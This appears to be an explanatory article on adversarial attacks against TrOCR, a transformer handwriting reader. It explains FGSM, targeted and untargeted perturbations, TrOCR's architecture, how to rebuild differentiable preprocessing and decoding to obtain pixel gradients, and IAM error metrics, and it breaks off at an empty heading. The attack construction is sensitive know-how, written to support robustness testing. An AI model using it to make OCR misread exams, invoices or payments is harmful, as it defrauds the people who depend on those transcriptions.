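# Adversarial perturbations against TrOCR and other transformer models that read handwriting

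## Handwriting recognition and adversarial perturbations: the background

Handwriting recognition converts handwriting into text that a computer can store and search. Archives use it on old manuscripts, and offices use it to enter data from paper forms. TrOCR is one model for this task. It takes a line image (a picture cropped to one line of text) and outputs the characters. It is a transformer, the type of neural network also used in today's large language models.

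An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model's output wrong. In neural networks that take images as input, even very slight perturbations can cause large errors. Beerens and Higham (2023) showed in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* that TrOCR is vulnerable too.

### What a handwriting reader has to work with

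Online handwriting recognition works from a record of the pen's movement, such as a tablet makes of a stylus, including the position of the tip, its pressure and its tilt. It is generally easier than offline recognition, which works from a scan or photograph, because the order and direction of the strokes help identify each letter. Offline software sees only the finished marks and has to cope with every writer's slant, spacing and loops without knowing how the pen moved. Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025), in *Handwritten Text Recognition*, note that recorded pen movements can be turned into an image, but not the other way round. TrOCR works offline, so an attacker works with the pixels of an image.

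A scanned page usually passes through several programs before a model reads any of it. In the pipeline that Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, describe, software first finds the regions that contain text and cuts them into single lines. It then rescales each line image to match what the recognition model saw in training. The model reads the lines one by one, and the system joins up the results. (OCR, optical character recognition, is the general name for reading text from images, whether print or handwriting.)

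Handwriting recognition systems cut pages into lines mostly for historical reasons. Many models that read single lines squash the image vertically, treat each narrow column as part of one character, and read the columns from left to right. This fails on a paragraph because a single column passes through letters from several lines. TrOCR cuts its input into square patches instead of squashing it, but it also expects one line at a time. Newer models read whole paragraphs or pages directly, and Garrido-Munoz and colleagues regard that approach as the state of the art.

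### How an attacker finds the right change

Most small changes to an image have little effect on how a classifier labels it, and the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. When they added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right when they instead used perturbations computed specifically for it, which were about sixteen times smaller by root-mean-square size.

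An attacker can find a bad direction with the same mathematics that trained the model. Training relies on a *loss*, a number that is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability and high when it doesn't. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes. In training, the slopes show how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels instead. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds all of these slopes in a single pass with little computation.

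Each pixel now has a number attached. If the number is positive, brightening that pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening does. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small step in whichever direction hurts:

Δx = δ · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct text, L the loss and ∇ₓ L its gradient with respect to the pixels. The step δ is the most that any pixel may change, and "sign" keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is the best single step if the limit applies to each pixel separately and the loss is roughly linear over so short a distance. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the best step is in the direction of the gradient, so pixels that affect the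 loss more change more.

### A toy model with 10,000 pixels

Changes too small to see can add up, as a linear model shows. Suppose a program classifies pictures as 3s or 7s. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. It outputs "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and one picture of a 3 has a score of 1.5.

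Now change each pixel by one grey level, a single step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file, or about 0.004. Darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative ones. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002. With four pixels the total drop is 0.0008, which is nothing. With 10,000 pixels, a picture 100 by 100, it is 2.0. The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the program answers "7". (This ignores the fact that a pure white pixel can't get any brighter.)

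If the attacker had instead chosen each pixel's direction at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The typical shift would be about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller. The answer would stay the same, so random noise is a poor test of a model.

In general, the largest possible shift equals the number of pixels times the step times the average size of a weight. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, derives this formula. More pixels therefore help the attacker only if the weights don't shrink in proportion. If a model had ten times the pixels but weights a tenth of the size, the extra pixels would give the attacker no advantage.

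Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same experiment on a real linear classifier for 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The step was 0.25, or roughly 64 grey levels, which is a visible change. They allowed a step this large because people could still read the digits easily. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so fewer small changes add up than in the toy example.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against that explanation. In its experiments, a clean image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. The toy model's arithmetic is correct, but these results make it doubtful as an explanation of why deep networks fail. FGSM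 still works on them because the gradient can point towards a misclassified input even if the network isn't linear along the way.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute its gradients. Anyone could attack TrOCR this way, because its weights are public. Beerens and Higham loaded them through a free software library from Hugging Face.

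In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output. The difficulty depends on whether the service returns a confidence score or only text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with the text-only case. The attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the results, or compute it on a substitute model and hope that the perturbation also works on the real one. Neither method works as well as having the real model's weights, so security researchers treat a white-box test, in which the attacker has them, as the worst case. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe the result of such a test as an upper bound on the damage an attacker may do. In practice, the test can underestimate that damage if the tester uses a weak attack.

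An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. The formula above is an example, since it increases the loss for the correct text. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a text chosen in advance. The attacker therefore changes the pixels to reduce the loss for the chosen text, which puts a minus sign in front of δ. In an example from Beerens and Higham, TrOCR correctly read a scanned sentence in Beerens's handwriting as "A robot may not injure a human being". After a targeted perturbation that the eye could not detect, it read "not" as "now".

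### Why text is different from a label

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. MNIST has ten labels, so a classifier can mislabel a digit in nine ways. A model that reads text outputs a sequence of any length, so it can make many more different errors. With an alphabet of 80 symbols, a 40-character line has about 10⁷⁶ possible incorrect transcriptions of the same length.

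An untargeted attack can succeed rather easily, because any error counts, from a missing comma to a line of nonsense. Sun and colleagues point out that text recognition has no fixed equivalent of "misclassification", so the tester has to decide how wrong the output must be. Testers usually measure the degree of error. The character error rate (CER) is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. It can exceed 1, because a model can add any amount of text that was never on the page.

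The variable length of the output makes targeted attacks harder, because every character has to come out as planned and the output has to stop in the right place. Song and Shmatikov also warn that a perturbation that changes certain letters in one word may fail on the same letters in another, because the model's reading of a letter depends on its surroundings. However, language also helps the attacker, because a small change to a text can greatly change its meaning. Changing one letter of "not" reversed the meaning of the robot sentence and left it grammatical, so a person who saw only the output would have no reason to check it.

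### From spam filters to TrOCR

Adversarial perturbations predate the current generation of neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a message past a linear classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced gradient-based attacks on a wider range of classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. In one of its demonstrations, which the software library *AdversariaLib* (2016) reproduces, gradient descent alters a handwritten 3 step by step until a linear classifier labels it a 7.

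In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples" and started research on such examples in deep image classifiers. They also found that a perturbation computed for one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data.

Attacks on text readers came later. In 2018 Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source reader, on printed text, and in 2020 Chen and Xu hid perturbations in watermarks. Both targets were older designs than TrOCR. In 2023 Boucher and colleagues attacked TrOCR by adding diacritics (accents and similar marks) to printed text, rather than by slightly changing pixel values.

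Beerens and Higham posted their preprint on 28 November 2023. To the best of their knowledge, it was the first study of small image perturbations against a model like TrOCR. Given Boucher's work, the claim covers only what that wording states. *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted the article on 8 January 2026. Their abstract for the accepted version repeats the main untargeted finding, a CER above 1 from perturbations the eye does not notice. Attacks and defences have both improved in the meantime, "without a clear winner" according to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026) quote in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*.

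### What could go wrong, and whether it has

Beerens and Higham point to exam marking, where handwriting recognition can be part of an automated system. The draft EU AI Act already classed the assessment of students as high-risk. A student who uploads a scan of an answer controls the image that the model will read, as does anyone who submits a form or a claim as a file. In payments, a single wrong digit could change the amount or send the money to the wrong account. Sun and colleagues mention invoices, contracts and identity documents that an attacker might want a machine to misread. A legal record that has lost a "not" is worse than one full of gibberish, because people notice gibberish.

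These are hypothetical scenarios, and neither Beerens and Higham nor Sun and colleagues document a real incident. The closest case in the literature is email spam. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2006 and 2007, spammers put their messages into images, mail filters began to extract the text with OCR, and the spammers responded by covering the images with random noise. This was a real, financially motivated attack on text readers, but the noise was visible and the spammers had not computed it from a gradient.

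Evidence from other fields supports this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and repeatedly objects that academics carried out the attack without malice and that it's unclear who else would want to. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer networks for break-ins, on the grounds that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it.

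That reason is weaker for TrOCR because anyone can download its weights, although an attacker would still need to know that the target uses it. The bigger doubt is whether an attacker would have a motive. A fraudster who controls the image of an invoice can edit the amount directly. An invisible perturbation is worth the extra effort mainly when a person will also look at the image and trust the machine's transcription of it.

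## How TrOCR turns a line image into text

TrOCR consists of two transformers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a line image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder writes the text from those vectors, one piece at a time. In *TrOCR*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2021) presented this as a simple design. It doesn't use the convolutional layers (small filters that slide across an image) that earlier text readers relied on, and it needs no separate language model to correct its output.

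Following one line of handwriting through TrOCR helps explain an attack, because an attacker goes through the same steps in reverse, from the text back to the pixels. The line `industry, " Mr. Brown commented icily. " Let us have a` comes from the IAM Handwriting Database, the collection of handwritten English that researchers most often use to test recognition models. Hugging Face's *TrOCR* documentation page uses it as a demonstration, and the model transcribes it correctly.

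### From line image to patches

The software first resizes every line image to 384×384 pixels, whatever its original shape. If the scan of the Mr. Brown line is 1,800 pixels wide and 120 high, resizing shrinks the width by a factor of 4.7 and stretches the height by 3.2, so each letter becomes fifteen times narrower relative to its height. The line's 54 characters, including spaces, then have about 7 pixels of width each.

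Other handwriting readers avoid this distortion by keeping each line's proportions. The one in *DRetHTR* (2026) scales each line to a height of 64 pixels and fills the rest of a 2,227-pixel-wide strip with white. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) compares TrOCR with an older type of network that scales each line to a height of 128 pixels. TrOCR probably uses a square format because its encoder started from image models trained on photographs.

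The software then rescales the brightness values from 0–255 to 0–1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. If both are 0.5, black becomes −1 and white becomes 1. This doubles the size of one grey level from 0.0039 to 0.0078, so anyone reporting a perturbation's size has to say whether they measured it before or after the subtraction and division.

TrOCR then cuts the square into 576 patches of 16×16 pixels, 24 across and 24 down. Each patch covers an area of the original scan 75 pixels wide and only 5 high, a thin horizontal slice through two or three neighbouring letters. A tall letter such as the "d" in "industry" therefore spans many patches stacked vertically, and no single patch contains enough of the letter to identify it.

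Each patch holds 768 numbers, because every pixel has red, green and blue values (in a grey scan the three are the same). The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get the patch's vector, which has 384 numbers in the smallest TrOCR model and 1,024 in the largest. It then adds a *position embedding*, a learned vector that differs for each position in the sequence. Without it, the encoder would have no information about where on the line a patch came from.

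The patches form a single sequence, row by row, so a patch and the one directly below it are 24 positions apart. Nothing in the architecture marks them as neighbours. Li and colleagues consider this lack of built-in assumptions about images an advantage, but the model has to learn from examples which patches belong together.

The encoder also adds one vector that doesn't belong to any patch. This vector is left over from image classification, where it represents the whole image. The smallest model has a second such vector, left over from its encoder's original training, so its sequence has 578 vectors.

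### Self-attention in the encoder

Self-attention is the operation that lets the patches exchange information. Each layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update patch i, the layer compares its query with the key of every patch j, including its own. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results), divided by the square root of d, the length of the key vector, which keeps the scores from growing too large:

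sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The output for patch i is the weighted average of all the value vectors, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. With three patches and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. This averaging lets the patch that holds the top of the "d" take in information from the patches below it.

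Each layer of the smallest model has six *heads*, which do this in parallel with different matrices, and the layer combines their results. A small neural network then processes each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process with the new vectors. With 12 layers, the encoder computes about 24 million attention weights for one line of handwriting.

Two properties of self-attention help an attacker. First, the attention weights change smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can compute how each pixel affects them. Second, every patch can attend to every other, so each vector can depend on the whole image from the first layer onwards. For example, a perturbation in the white space at the end of the line can change the vectors for "industry" at the start.

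### Writing the text one token at a time

The decoder writes in *tokens*, pieces of text ranging from one character to a whole word, which it picks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 50,265 tokens in Hugging Face's default settings for TrOCR and 64,044 in a configuration file there for a small TrOCR model. Common words tend to be a single token and rare ones several. In a printed example from Li and colleagues, the decoder writes "LICENSEE" as L, IC, ENSE and E. The small model used 31,081 tokens for the 2,915 lines of their IAM test set, or about eleven per line.

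Decoding begins with a special start token. Each decoder layer first applies self-attention to the tokens so far, with a mask that gives later positions zero weight. The mask matters in training, when the input contains the whole correct text and the decoder could otherwise copy the next token from it. It has no effect when the decoder is generating text, since there are no later tokens yet.

The layer then applies *encoder-decoder attention*. The formula is the same as before, but the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. For each new token, the layer computes a weight for each of the 578 encoder vectors and takes their weighted average. After the decoder has written "Mr.", for example, a well-trained model should put most of the weight on vectors with information about "Brown". The image affects the text only through this attention, so any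 perturbation has to work by changing the encoder vectors.

After the last layer, a final matrix produces one *logit* for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and softmax turns the logits h₁ to h_V (V is the size of the vocabulary) into probabilities:

p(token j) = exp(hⱼ) / (exp(h₁) + … + exp(h_V))

The decoder adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the process until it outputs an end token or reaches a maximum length. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input used to predict every later token.

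The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable. Beerens and Higham therefore leave probabilities out of their description of decoding and treat TrOCR as a function from an image to a table of logits, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

*Greedy decoding* takes the token with the highest logit at every step and never revises its choice. *Beam search* tracks several partial transcriptions, extends each one, and keeps those with the highest overall probability.

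Greedy decoding and beam search can produce different transcriptions. Suppose the first "m" in a handwritten "commented" looks like "rn", and the decoder gives "corn" a probability of 0.6 and "com" 0.4. After "corn", no token fits the rest of the word well, and the best continuation gets 0.5. After "com", the token "mented" gets 0.9. Greedy decoding keeps only "corn", so its result has a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search also keeps "com" and returns "commented", with a total probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

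Li and colleagues used beam search with a width of 10, keeping ten candidates at each step. The library most people use, Hugging Face's Transformers, decodes greedily unless the user or the model's own settings change it, according to the *Transformers documentation*. Beerens and Higham also decoded greedily, taking the highest logit at each position, so the system they attacked differed slightly from the one Li and colleagues scored.

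It's hard to say how much this matters. Beam search might correct a line where the attack has made one wrong token slightly more likely than the right one, as in the "corn" example. It seems less likely to help when the attack has lowered the probability of the correct text at every position, since there may be no good candidate to keep. Anyone testing a system that uses beam search should run the attack with it switched on.

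### Three sizes, built from existing models

Li and colleagues started training TrOCR from published image models for the encoder and published language models for the decoder. They released the combination in three sizes. In the table, width means the number of values in each vector.

| Size | Parameters | Encoder starts from | Encoder layers and width | Decoder starts from | Decoder layers and width |
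|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62 million | DeiT-small | 12 layers, 384 | MiniLM | 6 layers, 256 |
| Base | 334 million | BEiT-base | 12 layers, 768 | RoBERTa-large | 12 layers, 1,024 |
| Large | 558 million | BEiT-large | 24 layers, 1,024 | RoBERTa-large | 12 layers, 1,024 |

DeiT is an image classifier that learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, partly by imitating a stronger classifier. BEiT learned by filling in hidden patches of images. RoBERTa is a language model that learned by filling in hidden words, and MiniLM is a compressed language model that learned to reproduce the self-attention of a larger one. TrOCR's larger decoders use only the last 12 layers of RoBERTa-large.

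The language models were trained without images, so they had no encoder-decoder attention layers. Li and colleagues added these layers with random starting weights. The connection between image and text is the only part of TrOCR learned entirely from its training on text recognition.

Beerens and Higham attacked the small model, in which DeiT is the encoder and MiniLM the decoder, as Li and colleagues state. Beerens and Higham mistakenly swap the two roles in their description, but DeiT is an image model and can't write text. Hugging Face's page for the model, *TrOCR (small-sized model, fine-tuned on IAM)*, also lists DeiT as the encoder. It gives the decoder's origin as UniLM, which is the name of the code repository from which Li and colleagues took MiniLM. Beerens and Higham's mistake doesn't affect any results, because they loaded the finished model rather than assembling it themselves.

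Beerens and Higham chose the small model partly because it let them run more experiments, since an attack may send the same image through the model dozens of times. Li and colleagues found that the small model transcribed 8.4 lines a second and the large one 4.4. Beerens and Higham's other reason was earlier research in which smaller models were generally harder to attack. If that holds for TrOCR, the base and large models should be at least as vulnerable as the small one, but the experiments don't test this. The large model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary handwriting, but that doesn't show that it is harder to attack.

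### How it learned to read

During training, the decoder receives the image x together with the correct text, shifted by one place, and has to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. The loss adds up how improbable each correct token was:

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x)

A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Beerens and Higham increase this same loss when they apply the fast gradient sign method to TrOCR.

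Training had three stages:

1. Li and colleagues collected two million pages from PDF files on the internet and cut them into 684 million lines of printed text. Since the files were digital from the start, the images were clean and the correct text came with them.
2. They generated handwriting-like lines by setting text from Wikipedia in 5,427 handwriting fonts. Together with an existing synthetic collection, this came to 17.9 million lines.
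3. They finished on IAM, whose training set has 6,161 lines by real writers.

Real handwriting was a tiny part of TrOCR's training data, about one line for every 114,000 printed or synthetic ones. Fonts also repeat each letter in much the same form, which people don't do. *Transcribing Lines of Handwritten Text Using TrOCR*, by Bottaioli, Parres and Chen, points out that all the handwriting models are for single lines of English. Users with other material usually train a model further. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* started from a version of the large model already trained on 178,000 lines of medieval and early modern handwriting.

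Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the training contributed, though on printed receipts and not on handwriting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of output words that were right with the share of the receipt's words that the model found. The model scored 38 when trained from random weights on the receipts alone. Starting from existing image and language models raised this to 73, distorting the training images raised it to 82, and the first stage of training on printed lines brought it to 95.5. The second stage, which for receipts also used printed text, added less than half a point. The parts were added one after another, so the gains depend partly on the order, but this architecture clearly reads badly without a great deal of earlier training.

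The distortions in that experiment are known as *data augmentation*. For each printed or handwritten line, the training program picked one of seven options with equal probability. One was to leave the image alone. The others were:

- rotation by up to 10 degrees either way
- blurring
- dilation, which in image processing means growing the bright or dark regions
- erosion, the opposite operation
- downscaling, which lowers the resolution
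- underlining

These distortions imitate what happens to real documents, such as a page lying crooked on the scanner or a pen leaving a thick line. The program chose them at random, so none of them is adversarial. The random noise that *DRetHTR* adds to its list of distortions isn't adversarial either. So TrOCR's training did not prepare it for the perturbations that Beerens and Higham used.

### What an attacker has to rebuild

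Having TrOCR's weights isn't quite enough for a white-box attack, because the standard software is made for reading text, not for computing gradients. Beerens and Higham found that backpropagation didn't work through the library's preprocessing or its decoding function. They wrote an equivalent preprocessing function that allowed backpropagation, and carried out the decoding steps themselves.

The mathematics of the preprocessing is easy. If we ignore rounding, resizing makes each new pixel a weighted sum of nearby old ones, so we can write it as a matrix R. For the Mr. Brown line, R turns 216,000 pixels into 147,456. With mean m and standard deviation s, the encoder receives

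z = (Rx − m) / s

and the chain rule gives the gradient for the original pixels:

∇ₓL = Rᵀ ∇_z L / s

Here Rᵀ, the transpose of R, spreads the gradient at each pixel of the square back over the original pixels that contributed to it. This gives the attacker a gradient for the line image, which is what a handwriting service receives. If the attacker perturbed the 384×384 square directly, stretching it back into a line and letting the service squash it again would blur the perturbation.

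The obstacle was that PyTorch, which Beerens and Higham used to compute gradients, can only backpropagate through operations it has recorded. If an ordinary image library does the preprocessing, the record starts at the resized square and the gradient stops there. This may have changed since 2023. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, preprocessing now runs by default on torchvision, a companion library to PyTorch, and the older method remains available for older models. Hugging Face doesn't state whether gradients pass through the whole of the new version, so a tester has to check.

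Decoding causes a deeper problem because it picks the token with the highest logit. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that choice the same and occasionally switches it to a different token, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless to an attacker. The library's decoding function also turns off gradient recording. Users in the forum thread *How to output loss from model.generate()?* found ways to turn it back on, but one of them then got an error because the function had overwritten values that backpropagation needed.

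The thread also contains a better method, which works for TrOCR because of how the mask operates. A token's logits depend only on the image and the tokens before it. Once the text is known, a single pass can therefore compute the logits for every position at once, exactly as in training. The procedure for one gradient is:

1. Run the ordinary decoder and keep the tokens it writes.
2. Send the image through the differentiable preprocessing and the encoder, and give the decoder those tokens as if they were the correct text.
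3. Compute a loss from the logits.
4. Backpropagate to the original pixels.

To steer the output away from the true transcription or towards a chosen one, the attacker replaces the tokens from step 1 with that text. One user in the thread compared this method with the modified decoding function on a text-only model and found nearly the same logits but noticeably different gradients. The user considered the separate pass safer.

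This procedure computes the gradient with the earlier tokens held fixed. The gradient measures how a pixel affects the eleventh token if the first ten stay the same, which is no longer true once the attack changes one of them. The attacker can rerun the decoder after each step and compute a new gradient from the new text.

A homemade copy of the preprocessing also has to match the original closely. Hugging Face keeps the older version of its preprocessing available for people who need exactly the same numbers as before, which implies that the newer version gives slightly different ones. Such small differences hardly matter for reading, but they can matter for a perturbation, which may be smaller than one grey level. Some versions of TrOCR differ much more. Qualcomm's *TrOCR*, a version of the small model for mobile devices, takes images of 320×320 pixels, so both the resizing and the patches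 are different.

Two checks catch most mistakes. The tester can run the same line image through the copy of the preprocessing and the library's version, then compare the results pixel by pixel. To check the gradient, the tester can slightly change one pixel of the original image, with the text held fixed, and see whether the loss changes by about the amount the gradient predicts. The finished image should then go through the unmodified library to confirm that the attack works outside the attacker's copy.

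## Measuring normal error on handwriting benchmarks

Every handwriting recognition model makes some mistakes on unperturbed images, so a tester needs to know this clean error before attributing any mistakes to an attack. Testers usually measure TrOCR's clean error on the IAM benchmark, which Li and colleagues used to evaluate the model and Beerens and Higham used to attack it.

### What IAM contains

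IAM first came out in 1999. Its sentences come from the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, a collection of British English texts, as *No Padding Please* (2019) notes. Each form showed a printed passage and the writer copied it by hand underneath, so the original scans contain the same text twice. *Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition* (2022) therefore leaves out the printed half.

The collection has 1,539 pages by 657 people. *Boosting Handwriting Text Recognition in Small Databases with Transfer Learning* (2018) counts 13,353 lines, scanned at 300 dots per inch with 256 grey levels. The lines use 79 different characters, including the space. *DRetHTR* reports that they range from 100×45 to 2,270×152 pixels and from 4 to 93 characters. *Single-sample writers* (2020) counts 356 people who supplied a single sample and one who supplied 59.

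IAM is fairly easy material. Its writers copied modern English prose onto clean paper for researchers, and probably wrote more legibly than usual. The text also suits a model that knows English well, and the system in *No Padding Please* used a language model trained on the unused parts of the corpus the text came from. A low error on IAM therefore doesn't imply a low error on invoices or exam scripts.

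### The competing splits

Researchers divide IAM into lines for training, lines for validation (checking progress during training) and lines for the final test. Unfortunately they don't all divide it the same way. Shonenkov, Karachev and colleagues (2021), in *StackMix and Blot Augmentations for Handwritten Text Recognition*, list four versions and complain that none of them carries the label "standard":

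| Split | Training lines | Validation lines | Test lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM-A (Aachen) | 6,161 | 966 | 2,915 |
| IAM-B | 6,482 | 976 | 2,915 |
| IAM-C | 6,161 | 940 | 1,861 |
| IAM-D | 9,652 | 1,840 | 1,861 |

Li and colleagues used the Aachen split. Beerens and Higham attacked 1,861 images of handwriting by 128 writers, which matches the test set of IAM-C and IAM-D. *Attribute CNNs for Word Spotting in Handwritten Documents* (2017) gives the same test size for the partition it calls official. In another variant, *Boosting Handwriting Text Recognition in Small Databases with Transfer Learning* adds a validation set of 940 lines to the 1,861 and tests on all 2,801.

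TrOCR's published clean error and the attack results come from different lines. Subtracting one from the other would mix the effect of the attack with the effects of changing the test set and switching from beam search to greedy decoding. The better baseline is the unperturbed score on the attacked lines, which Beerens and Higham include as the starting point of their curves. The choice of baseline hardly matters for their main finding, a CER above 1, because no plausible selection of IAM lines would raise TrOCR's clean error from 4% to 100%.

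Papers still confuse the IAM splits. In *Scaling State-Space Models from Lines to Paragraphs*, Agbeti-Messan, Paquet and colleagues (2026) give the sizes of IAM-C but call it the Aachen split, and they compare their result with scores from the 2,915-line test. Their model's CER was 8.21%, about twice that of the small TrOCR, so the split probably doesn't change their conclusion. But it could easily change the order of two models that differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

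### Whether TrOCR had seen the attacked lines

If some of the 1,861 lines were also in TrOCR's training data, the model might have partly memorised them. Its clean error would then look too low, and it would probably be harder to fool on those lines than on new handwriting.

An overlap between TrOCR's training lines and the attacked lines seems unlikely. IAM-A and IAM-C both have 6,161 training lines. Li and colleagues also report that their training lines come from 747 forms. Agbeti-Messan and colleagues report 747 training paragraphs in a paragraph version whose 232-paragraph test set differs from Aachen's. Two different training sets would be unlikely to match on both numbers. If the training lines are the same, TrOCR never trained on the attacked lines or any other writing by those 128 people, because the official partition puts each writer in only one part.

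Matching totals aren't proof, but Shonenkov and colleagues published the list of lines in each split, so anyone repeating the attack can check by comparing the two lists. Some of the attacked lines could still be in Aachen's validation set, which would be a smaller problem because training doesn't adjust the weights to fit validation lines.

### Character error rate, with three examples

Written as a formula, the character error rate is

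CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest correction, and N is the length of the correct text. Spaces and punctuation count as characters. Li and colleagues treat capitals and small letters as different characters, so reading "Brown" as "brown" is an error.

Suppose TrOCR makes an ordinary mistake and reads "commented" in the Mr. Brown line as "cornmented". Correcting it takes one substitution ("r" becomes "m") and one deletion (the "n"). The line has 54 characters, so the CER is 2/54, or 3.7%.

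CER can exceed 100% when the output is longer than the correct text. Suppose a line contains only "Yes." and the model outputs "not at all". The two have no characters in common, so correcting the output takes four substitutions and six deletions. The CER is 10/4, or 250%.

Any output more than twice as long as the correct text has a CER above 1, because deleting the surplus alone takes more edits than the correct text has characters. An output no longer than the correct text can't have a CER above 1. A blank output scores exactly 1, so a model with a higher CER did worse than if it had written nothing. An output that has nothing to do with the line can still score 0.8, because two unrelated English sentences of the same length usually share a few letters and spaces in the same order.

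The targeted attack that turned "not" into "now" in "A robot may not injure a human being" reversed the sentence's meaning by changing one of its 36 characters, for a CER of 1/36, or 2.8%. Every TrOCR model, including the largest, has a higher average CER on clean images, so a tester who looked only at average CER would mistake the attack for ordinary error.

A test report also has to state how it combines errors across lines into a single CER. Shonenkov and colleagues add up the edits over the whole test set and divide by the total number of characters. The alternative is to compute a CER for each line and average those. If one line of 10 characters has five errors and another of 90 characters has none, the first method gives a CER of 5% and the second gives 25%.

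Beerens and Higham report a mean CER, apparently averaged over lines. Short lines can strongly affect this kind of mean under attack, because a short line can reach a very high CER if the model keeps generating text. The median, or the share of lines above some CER threshold, would also be useful.

### Word error rate and exact matches

The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters. If we count everything between spaces as a word, "cornmented" is one error in eleven words, or 9%, and "now" is one in eight, or 12.5%. The exact-match rate, a stricter measure, is the share of lines that the model transcribes without error, and both of these lines fail.

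WER and CER can rank two systems differently. *DRetHTR* compares a version of its model that outputs single characters with one that outputs short pieces of words from a vocabulary of 500. The character version had a lower CER (2.26% against 2.36%) but a higher WER (6.55% against 4.81%), because its errors were spread across more words.

*ExpertHTR* (2026) reports a similar difference. One model tended to replace a difficult word with a common one, while the other stayed close to the written shape, for example reading "Peupliers" as "Perpilliers". CER penalises the second kind of mistake less, while WER counts both the same. The common word may well be worse for someone checking the output, because a spelling checker will accept it.

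The exact-match rate depends on how errors are distributed across lines, which a pooled CER does not show. *CNN-BiLSTM model for English Handwriting Recognition* (Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu, 2023) reports a CER of 3.59% and a WER of 9.44% on IAM with an older type of network. If each character had an independent 3.6% chance of being wrong, about 16% of 50-character lines would contain no errors (0.964⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16). If the errors were concentrated in a few badly misread lines, many more lines would be error-free at the same CER.

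How much error a user can tolerate also depends on how the errors are distributed. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, corrupted transcriptions of Greek papyri to CERs between 1% and 50% and tested whether software could still date, classify and search them. They believe that real recognition errors do less harm than artificial ones at the same CER, because real errors come in runs and leave more of the text intact. An attacker has no reason to leave the useful parts intact, so such tolerances shouldn't be applied to attacks.

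None of these measures accounts for meaning. Misreading "not" as "now" gets the same score as misreading it as "nof", which is harmless. In a targeted test, the tester therefore has to check separately whether the output equals the text the attacker chose.

### Clean scores, from TrOCR to its successors

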